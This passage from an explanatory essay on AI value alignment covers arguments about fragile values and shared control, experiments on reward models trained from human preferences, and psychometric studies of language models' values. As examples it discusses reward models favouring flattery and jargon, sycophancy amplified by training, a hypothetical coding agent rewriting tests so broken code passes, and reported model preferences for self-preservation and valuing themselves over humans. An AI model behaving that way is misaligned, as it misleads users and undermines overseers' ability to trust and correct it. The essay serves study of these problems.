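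Carlsmith points out that people change when they read a book or fall in love, so someone who took fragility seriously enough could not trust even their own future self with the universe. He does not accept this absurd conclusion, and he expects a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. Because the argument leads this far, he questions its premises, especially the assumption that a single agent will control everything and optimize as hard as it can.

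### Values that are hard to satisfy

In *No Easy Eutopia*, the Forethought essay that suggested the multiplicative model, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on most moral views, very few futures would achieve at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically reach.

On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a wonderful civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect a few uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, so even a civilization that used every galaxy could miss most of the possible value. They cite Dostoevsky's claim that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic attacks were worth ten years of life. They suspect he was exaggerating, but point out that other minds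 might be capable of much better experiences than his.

This makes a linear view demanding, but not every difference between linear views is disastrous. Suppose two people value only pleasure and knowledge. One weights them 0.6 and 0.4, and the other reverses the weights. The ratios of their weights differ by a factor of 2.25, so each would get at least 44% of the attainable value in the other's ideal future, however rare the best uses of a galaxy are. This guarantee fails if the two people disagree about what counts as pleasure. One person's best use of a galaxy might then be among the billions of uses that the other considers nearly worthless.

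We might hope that views with an upper limit on value are easier to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most are not:

- **The limit applies to the whole universe.** The universe is so large that humanity can affect only a tiny part of its total value. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so the view is linear in practice.
- **The limit applies to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things count separately.** Suppose one solar system of flourishing is enough to get more than halfway to the limit on good, and bad things count equally. If humanity settles 10²² stars and only one part in 10²² goes badly, that is a whole solar system's worth of bad things. It cancels more than half of the maximum, even though everything else goes perfectly.
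- **The limit applies to humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad from good.** One bad solar system then hardly matters, and many futures are close to ideal. But if a million galaxies of good and bad things cancelled out exactly, adding one happy solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one, which seems strange.

When good and bad things count separately, reweighting them can change whether a future is judged good or bad overall. Suppose the good things in a future have reached their limit of 1, and two people give its few bad things weights of 0.3 and 3. The first person values the future at 0.7 and the second at −2, which is worse than human extinction.

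### Diminishing returns

The most direct reply is that most good things matter less as we get more of them. In the table, these diminishing returns reduce the loss from reweighting from 60% to 24%. But they also increase the losses from omission and invention, so they support the contrast between human and AI errors only if they are fairly strong.

They also have to apply to everything a person wants. Suppose someone's value is 100 × ln(comfort) + monuments, where each unit of money buys one unit of either. An extra unit of comfort is worth more than a monument until the person has 100 units of comfort. Someone with no more than 100 units of money would therefore buy no monuments, and nobody could tell from their spending that they wanted any. With a million units, they would spend 99.99% of it on monuments. If two people's values differed only in what kind of monument they wanted, they could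 live identical lives today and still want the galaxies filled with different monuments.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers a hopeful version of this argument. Selfish wants may be quick to satisfy, so enormously rich people might spend most of their wealth helping others. But some selfish wants could keep growing, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about people with millions of times more money, but it does not suggest that people automatically give most of their wealth away once they are rich enough.

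### Convergence on reflection

People might also come to agree if they had better information and time to think. Many moral disputes are partly about facts, as with the widow and the fish, and advanced AI could settle some of these disputes. But Carlsmith calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

*Convergence and Compromise* also gives reasons for doubt. People today agree about health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

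The essay argues that objective moral truths would not solve the problem even if they existed. People might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, people with different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Even two utilitarians would do so only if they agreed on which of countless possible experiences is best.

The last argument is persuasive about the rules for scoring concerns, which have to match closely, but it matters less for weights. If reflection led people to the same concerns and scoring rules, and to weight ratios within 10% of each other, they would not need to agree on the exact weights.

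### Sharing control

The remaining reply is that no single person has to control everything. Suppose the person in the table shares the land equally with a stranger who has the swapped weights. Each uses half the land according to their own weights, and each cares how well all three concerns are met across both halves.

| Value | Person's loss if the stranger controls everything | Person's loss if each controls half |
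|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 30% |
| Square root | 24% | 6% |
| Logarithmic | 24% | 6% |

Sharing control also protects against omission. In the logarithmic case, a system that dropped the smallest concern caused an unlimited loss. If the person controlled a tenth of the land and used all of it for that concern, the loss would be only 4%.

Trade can improve on this when people want different things. Forethought imagines that most people would be content with a happy civilization in the Milky Way, while a few utilitarians want to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want.

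With linear values, the person and the stranger cannot both do better than a 30% loss by trading land. To do better, they would need something that serves both of their main concerns at once. If a unit of land could provide 0.6 units of the first concern and 0.6 of the third, using all the land this way would reduce each party's loss to 16%. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which might satisfy people who value only bliss as well as people who value wisdom. Some people with similar values have no such option. Two believers who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

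Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless Bob gives her what she wants. On views where bad things outweigh good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value gained from trade.

Carlsmith thinks that human societies already rely heavily on the balance of power. People do not usually find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power, because laws, rivals and institutions stop them from getting it. AI could upset this balance, and having several AI systems instead of one would not necessarily restore it. If some systems maximized staples and others maximized thumbtacks, there might be no more room for people than if a single system maximized paperclips.

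A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that powerful newcomers with different values are not always a threat. Population growth adds people whose values differ from ours and reduces each person's share of power, but few of us would be better off in a world with a tenth as many people. The reader conceded that this argument might not apply to AI systems that formed a coalition against humans. The comparison also depends on newcomers having reasons to trade with existing people and respect their property. If AI systems became so capable that humans had nothing to offer them, humans might not be able to keep their property.

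## Experiments with reward models learned from human preferences

The damage from an AI system's value errors depends on which errors its training produces. Developers often train language models, the systems behind chatbots, with a reward model that has learned from human judgments how to score answers. Researchers can look directly for reweighted, omitted and invented concerns by giving a reward model altered answers and comparing its scores with people's choices.

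### From choices to scores

To train a reward model, developers show people a prompt and two answers and ask which is better. The model gives each answer a score r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a probability:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

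As RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* points out, one number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and everything else people care about in an answer. If that number is a weighted sum, the formula depends only on

r(A) − r(B) = w1·[v1(A) − v1(B)] + w2·[v2(A) − v2(B)] + …

A choice therefore provides evidence about a weight only if the two answers differ on that concern.

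### Personal weights on shared features

An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a system that always gives the majority's choice disappoints the other 49%. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives each person separate weights on shared features. This is the weighted sum again, except that software infers both the features and the weights from people's choices. For a new person, the software keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights.

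The researchers tested the method on computer-generated raters. Each rater either liked or disliked each of 13 hidden features, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different raters. They trained models on 60 raters and used them to predict the choices of 500 new ones. An ordinary reward model predicted 62.6% of the choices correctly. With personal weights, accuracy was 70.5% after 10 examples from each new rater and 79.0% after 90. The raters were always consistent, so the remaining errors came from the method, not noise.

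The model learned 32 features to achieve this, although the choices depended on only 13, so the number of learned features is a poor guide to the number of concerns. Barreto and colleagues also kept the ordinary reward model's features and fitted personal weights to them. Accuracy was only 62.9%, which suggests that training on pooled choices did not capture the features on which raters differed.

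However, every rater had a weight of +1 or −1 on the same 13 features. None could omit a feature or care about a fourteenth, so the experiment shows that the method can recover differences in weights when raters differ in no other way.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) applied a similar model to real people. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and they chose the number of shared features, between 2 and 50, by checking which number predicted best. One of their datasets was PRISM, which records the choices of 1,500 people from 75 countries. With about four examples from each new person, they reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model.

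### A software bug and a null result

A formatting bug inflated the LoRe results. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, in brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore tell the two apart by formatting alone. When they fixed this, accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model they had started from. Bose and colleagues told them that the bug had affected the published figures.

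Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part, and allowed negative weights. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with many more choices per person. On both datasets, the common part predicted choices better than the general-purpose reward model, but adding the personal part did not reliably improve the predictions.

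The table compares accuracy for people whose choices the researchers had not used to learn the shared features.

| Whose choices | Examples per new person | Same weights for everyone | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated raters | 10 | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| Computer-generated raters | 90 | 62.6% | 79.0% |
| PRISM, before the bug was known | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Community Alignment | 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
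| Community Alignment | 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

A null result can also mean that the method is too weak to detect a difference. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial disagreement to the PRISM data, with half the people favouring a feature and half opposing it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong difference in a dataset of that size. It could still miss a weaker difference, or one that the reward model's internal features do not represent.

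Other results are more favourable to personal weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reported better predictions on PRISM than a single reward model gave, using fewer than 10 answers from each new person. The bug in LoRe's code does not by itself undermine that finding. Newer methods keep the shared features but estimate the weights differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) treats each person's weights as uncertain, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns good starting weights for new people. It is not yet clear how much of real people's disagreement about chatbot answers these methods capture.

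There is better evidence for a common core. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a common score to each. The two scores correlated at 0.92 and predicted new choices almost equally well. But the common score from PRISM did worse on Community Alignment than the general-purpose reward model (59.8% against 63.6%), so what people appear to share depends on what researchers ask them about.

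*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted preferences into named categories and found that the same 21 covered most of them, both across a whole dataset and within single topics, even though people's preferences varied considerably between topics. The paper compares this to the finding that blending a few standard faces in different proportions can reproduce most of the variation between real faces.

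### What a good fit would prove

Even a model that predicted every choice would not prove that people have the same concerns, because it assumes shared features from the start. As in Carroll and Chang's model, a concern that only one person held would probably look like noise. In Community Alignment, the common score fails to predict about a third of choices. Some of those are surely careless clicks, but others could reflect unusual concerns.

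These models also cannot reliably identify omissions. Suppose a model has two learned features, A and B, and a person's weights on them are 1 and 0. An equally good model could use the features A + B and A − B, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Each answer gets the same score from both models, but only the first model has a zero weight. Eldagla and colleagues therefore compare people's complete scoring rules instead of interpreting single features. LoRe's ban on negative weights rules out some of these equivalent models, but it also prevents a single feature from representing something that one person likes and another dislikes.

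### Length, flattery and jargon

The bracket bug created an invented concern by accident, since nobody chose answers for their lack of brackets. Reward models also acquire unwanted preferences from correctly formatted data. Researchers noticed several years ago that reward models tend to score long answers highly. This correlation alone cannot show that the models are making a mistake, because long answers often contain more information.

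Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated five such features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) from the qualities that usually accompany them. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting were likely to be in both. This resembles the test for valuing something as an end, because it shows whether the reward model still scores jargon highly when the jargon brings no extra expertise.

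The study created 100 pairs for each feature, had three people judge each pair, and tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The commercial models chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

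The preference for lists was different because people mostly shared it. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but their choices differed from people's on only about 15% of pairs. This preference is hardly an invented concern, although people may like lists only because they are easy to read.

Small imbalances in the training data may explain some of these preferences. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward a sign of quality as if it were quality, much like the system in Marklund and colleagues' theorem that treated a means as an end.

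Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Their average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed, so developers who relied on that test might not have noticed the problem or the improvement.

Other researchers plant a false clue so that they know what the model should ignore. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to correct answers in the training data, then counting how often the trained system used it. The system used the phrase less often when trained with a reward model designed to ignore such clues. In a similar test in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a planted flattering opening reduced a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points on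 familiar kinds of question and 5.8 points on unfamiliar ones. These experiments show that reward models can learn to favor flattery from misleading data, but they don't show how often ordinary data has this effect.

### What further training does

A reward model's errors matter more once a language model trains on its scores. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models learn to give higher scores to answers that echo the user's views, and language models then amplify this bias because agreeing with the user reliably earns a high score.

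Correcting one error at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing a single bias redirects training towards others. It cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a system trained to exploit a reward model's bias towards either length or flattery became worse on both.

It also cites evidence that part of the preference for length is justified, because scores rise when the extra words add information. If developers tried to remove the invented concern with length by making scores completely independent of it, they could therefore penalize thoroughness, which people do care about.

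The clearest case in a widely used product is ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Although the reward applied only when the model used that personality, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it did not. OpenAI thinks training later models on earlier models' answers helped spread the habit. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become unusually common.

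OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training and still mentioned goblins too often, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them.

This is good evidence that a reward can favour something its designers never wanted, and that the resulting behaviour can outlast the reward. It is weaker evidence about what the language model values, since a verbal habit is not necessarily a goal. OpenAI did not say that this reward came from human choices, so the error may have a different source from the errors Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

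### Values missing from the choices

Reward models can omit a concern when the answers people choose between never differ on it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare this to offering only an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey (a tropical fruit), since their choice can't show that preference.

One study surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts. Most of the answers differed along two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel had found in the World Values Survey: traditional and religious versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. For example, a chatbot might comfort a grieving user by appealing to their faith or by saying that healing takes time. People's preferences varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models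 answered the same prompts in English, their answers nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of human preferences.

Developers usually collect preference data by drawing several answers from such models. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one that emphasized security. Standard training methods did poorly at learning a preference for either kind of answer from such data, even from PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models.

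The formula for r(A) − r(B) explains why. If both answers are equally secular, the term for tradition is zero whatever its weight, so a weight of 0 fits the data as well as a weight of 0.5. The trained system may still give tradition some weight, learned earlier from books and websites, but people's choices cannot correct that weight if it is wrong.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60% and the share with an answer about security to 53%, and standard methods learned both preferences much better. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset designed to bring out disagreement. Eldagla and colleagues' null result held even for this dataset, so it is harder to dismiss.

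### Auditing preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. Their software first searches for consistent differences between paired answers, without a preset list of values. It then estimates how each difference affects people's choices, after adjusting for length. Across seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features captured 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

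The datasets measured different things. PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a sensitive topic, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content. People's choices also conflicted across datasets. Users of one chatbot comparison site chose an answer 31 percentage points less often if it refused a request, but in another dataset people favoured deflecting unethical requests. Reddit users liked jokes that people elsewhere marked down. Mixing such datasets, as developers often do, may average out real differences between situations.

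In Community Alignment, people chose an answer 34 points less often if it emphasized sustainability. They may care little about the environment, or they may just dislike hearing about it when they ask for holiday tips. A reward model that learned only to mark down sustainability could also do so on questions where people would want the environment considered.

*Value Imprint* (2024) instead sorted the contents of three datasets into a fixed set of human values, and found that wisdom, knowledge and information seeking were the most common. But a common value doesn't affect which answer people choose if both answers express it equally. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that chosen and rejected answers in two standard datasets took similar positions on questions of value and differed mostly in wordiness, tone and style. Training on these choices did little to change the values that models had acquired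 in earlier training.

### Why omissions are harder to find

OpenAI's users and staff could see the goblins, and the company could count them, but an omitted concern leaves nothing comparable to count. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs. If none of the training pairs differ on a concern, the test pairs probably won't either, so a reward model that ignores the concern will lose no accuracy on them.

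Invented concerns can go unnoticed in this way too. The brackets in LoRe's data were also in the test pairs, so they made the results look better. But optimization tends to make an invented concern noticeable, because the system produces more and more of what that concern favors. Optimization can also leave an omitted concern so poorly satisfied that people notice the harm, but somebody then has to work out what is missing.

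This complicates Grace's comparison between learned values and learned faces. A face generator is trained on whole faces, nostrils included, while a reward model is trained only on which of two answers somebody preferred. If a model learned about faces from such choices, and both faces in every pair had nostrils, the choices would never show that nostrils matter. But the underlying language model was trained on text that mentions nostrils, which is a reason to expect fewer complete omissions than if the reward model learned from preference data alone.

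Auditors can look for an omission by writing two answers that differ only on the concern they are testing, as in the headstone test. Suppose one answer helps a lonely user make a friend, and the other secretly provides a simulated friend who is just as enjoyable. If a reward model gives both the same score, the model may omit the value of real friendship. Zhang and colleagues could run their version of this test because decades of surveys had identified tradition and security as values on which people differ. Auditors may have no such surveys to draw on for a concern that everyone takes for granted.

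## Observations of language models: do human value dimensions fit them?

A reward model only scores answers, but the chatbots that developers train with it can give advice, fill in questionnaires and choose between outcomes, so researchers can study them much as psychologists study people. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, warn that "values" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. They use such words only for regular patterns in what a model writes, without claiming anything about an inner state. Even in this sense, the dimensions on which people differ may or may not describe how models' answers differ.

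### A value list from model-written text

The dictionary studies began with words people had coined for what matters to them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, used text written by language models instead. Software picked out statements that seemed to express a value, and another model named the values behind them. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had a list of 123 values.

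They then gave each of 33 models 21 different opening instructions, making 693 combinations. Each combination answered 123 requests for advice, and software scored the answers on every value. Principal component analysis sorted most of the values into five factors. For each factor, the table shows the values that load most strongly on it and its strongest correlation with any of Schwartz's ten values, which the researchers also measured.

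| Factor | Strongest loadings | Strongest correlation with a Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence, 0.645 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security, −0.779 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security, 0.624 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement, 0.655 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism, 0.465 |

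Most of this resembles known human value dimensions. Risk-taking rises with self-direction and stimulation and falls with security, conformity and tradition, so it closely resembles Schwartz's axis between openness to change and preserving the existing order. Rationality is the exception, and the researchers took this as a sign that models' values diverge from human ones.

They also tested how well each system reproduced the correlations among the models' scores. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the five factors reached 0.68, compared with 0.23 for Schwartz's ten values and 0.56 for his four broader groups. On another common index, the five factors did slightly worse than both of Schwartz's systems. None of these systems fits well. By comparison, Davidov and colleagues decided not to compare 20 countries when an index of this kind fell to 0.82.

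The comparison also favoured the new system. The researchers derived the five factors from half of the data and tested them on the other half, but they used software to assign the values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. Any poor assignment would have made Schwartz's system look worse.

### New concerns or the assistant's job?

Of the 21 instructions, 20 told the model what to value: 19 covered values in Schwartz's refined theory, such as "having an exciting life" or "obeying all rules and laws", and one covered animal welfare. The model answered simply as a helpful assistant in only 33 of the 693 combinations. Factors drawn from these answers would partly describe the instructions, and the risk-taking and rule-following factors may have arisen in this way.

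Rationality is harder to explain this way, because no instruction mentioned logic or evidence. It may reflect differences between the models, which ranged from very small models to GPT-4o, since a more capable model probably gives better-reasoned advice. People also want objectivity, evidence, logic and neutrality from a good adviser, and Rokeach's list of human values included being logical.

A model with an invented concern for neutrality might refuse to recommend one medicine over another, even when a patient asked it to and the evidence clearly favoured one. A model that stayed neutral only when this helped the user could get the same score in the study.

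The method could also have hidden an invented concern. The model that named the values had learned from human values, so it would probably have labeled anything unusual as a human value. It might have classed ChatGPT's goblins as creativity. A concern equally strong in all 693 combinations would have produced no factor, like statement 7 in the invented survey.

### Schwartz's circle on request

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told seven models to imagine being a person who cared greatly about one of Schwartz's ten values, then gave them a 40-item version of his questionnaire. The researchers combined the answers into simulated populations and mapped the correlations between values. All seven models reproduced Schwartz's circle, scoring between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 means the model's map matches the human one exactly.

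The models evidently contain a lot of information about which values go together in people. A model told to value power also answers questions about other values the way people who value power typically do, although most of those values aren't mentioned in the instruction. But a model could give these answers without holding the values itself, and Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states.

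A better test would use models that nobody had told what to value, but their answers may be too similar for factor analysis. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into multiple-choice questions with four options, each expressing a different Schwartz value. They counted how often ten models and 47 people chose each value. The results for any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

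The average human result also correlated with the models' results at 0.99. This could mean that models share the typical person's priorities, or that the options written for some values, such as benevolence, were usually better advice.

### Models on a human map

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each set in 625 situations. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 people. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart on a version of the Wasserstein distance. Most models were further than that from even their nearest country, mainly because of differences in average scores rather than in how varied the answers were.

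This suggests that models express an unusual mixture of human values, but being far from every country does not by itself make their values inhuman. Zhang and colleagues report an average distance between people of 0.527, which is also more than 0.484.

Placing a model on the map does not show that the map's dimensions suit it. The scoring rule turns any set of answers into ten numbers, so even a program that always chose the first option would get a position. The researchers acknowledge that questionnaires designed for people may miss non-human features of a model's values.

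### Sorting 140 statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the structure of values more directly. They asked 35 people and 12 models to sort 140 moral statements into nine levels of importance, with a fixed number at each level. The researchers found three shared viewpoints in the people's rankings, which they called empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They used these viewpoints to calculate how far apart the statements were for people, then did the same for each model. The human and model distances never correlated above 0.18, and many of the correlations were close to zero.

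This is weaker evidence than it looks that human dimensions do not fit models, because the two structures came from different kinds of variation. The human one came from disagreements among 35 people, while each model's came from differences between ten runs of the same model. If one person sorted the statements ten times, the changes would mostly reflect doubt and carelessness, and we would have little reason to expect them to match the disagreements between people. Two models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no structure to compare.

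A simpler check correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint that matched it best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. But when the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated about as weakly with each other, at 0.10 or 0.30 depending on how much randomness they allowed.

### How a paperclip maximizer would score

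Zhang's ten scores, Zheng's statements and Huang's multiple-choice options are all based on Schwartz's theory. Such methods can show that a model gives human concerns unusual weights, but they have no item for a concern that no human holds.

Suppose an honest paperclip maximizer rates each of Schwartz's ten values from 1 to 6 by how important it is to its decisions. It gives power and security a 6 each, because it needs resources and must avoid being switched off, and gives the other eight a 1. Its average rating is 2, so after the usual centring it scores +4 on power and security and −1 on everything else. This profile looks like that of a ruthless but recognizable human being, and it doesn't show that the maximizer's goal is to make paperclips.

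If an invented concern makes some human values useful as means, the concern shows up as extra weight on those values. Adding a questionnaire item about paperclips would help only if somebody already suspected that concern.

Omissions are easier to look for, because a model that lacks a concern might give the lowest rating to every item about it, however researchers word them. But a chatbot might give pleasure a low rating only because it has no pleasures of its own, and it could still care about its users' pleasure.

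### Preferences from forced choices

Researchers can avoid a fixed list of values by asking models to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They required 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering A or B, then repeated the questions with the outcomes in reverse order.

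They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to match the answers as closely as possible:

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. If the parrot has a μ of 1, the property right has a μ of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

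Larger models chose more consistently. The largest models' preferences were cyclic (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the triples tested, compared with 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They also reported disturbing preferences, including cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

Consistency is weak evidence that a model cares about the outcomes, since ranking them alphabetically would also produce no cycles. The utilities don't identify the concerns behind the choices either. A model that ranks its own survival highly might value survival for its own sake, want to remain useful, or be imitating robots in fiction. Humans also value their own survival, so even the first explanation would involve an unusual inclusion weight rather than an invented concern.

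Forced choices also make it hard to tell a slight preference from a strong one. Someone who always takes £10.01 over £10 is as consistent as someone who always takes £1 million over £10. The formula estimates utilities from how often a model chooses each outcome, so applied to either pair alone, it would give an enormous difference in utility.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, allowed indifference as an answer when models compared two outcomes, and report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate. They also gave five models 180 survey questions and varied only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a response in words instead of a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

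Some methods are more fragile than others. Huang and colleagues compared five wordings of each task and found that the models' scores varied by 9.3% on the questionnaire but only 2.5% in the advice scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues balanced the order of their options, which protects against a bias toward answering A, but this does not help if the model tends to avoid choosing.

### Answers and actions

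Huang and colleagues found that models' answers to the questionnaire correlated only weakly (0.32) with their choices in the scenarios. People also show this gap, with a correlation of 0.41, but it means that a questionnaire is a poor guide even to what a model will recommend.

Recommending an action is also different from taking it. The scenarios described other people's problems, and the models lost nothing whichever option they picked. Ye and colleagues found that their five factors predicted with 87% accuracy which of two models was safer, compared with 81% and 74% for the two versions of Schwartz's system. But they measured the models' values from answers to the same prompts that the safety test used, so this did not test how the models behave elsewhere.

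Suppose a coding agent says, whenever asked, that honesty matters more than success, but when it can't finish a task, it rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes. A questionnaire would record a strong concern for honesty but have no item about passing tests.

One such incident would not establish what the agent was pursuing, because passing the tests might be a means to pleasing the user or ending the task quickly. Researchers could learn more by giving it tasks in which these goals conflict. For example, they could tell the agent that the user prefers an honest report of failure to a false pass, and that it can stop work as soon as it sends such a report. If it still spent hours altering the tests, that would be evidence that it valued passing them for its own sake.
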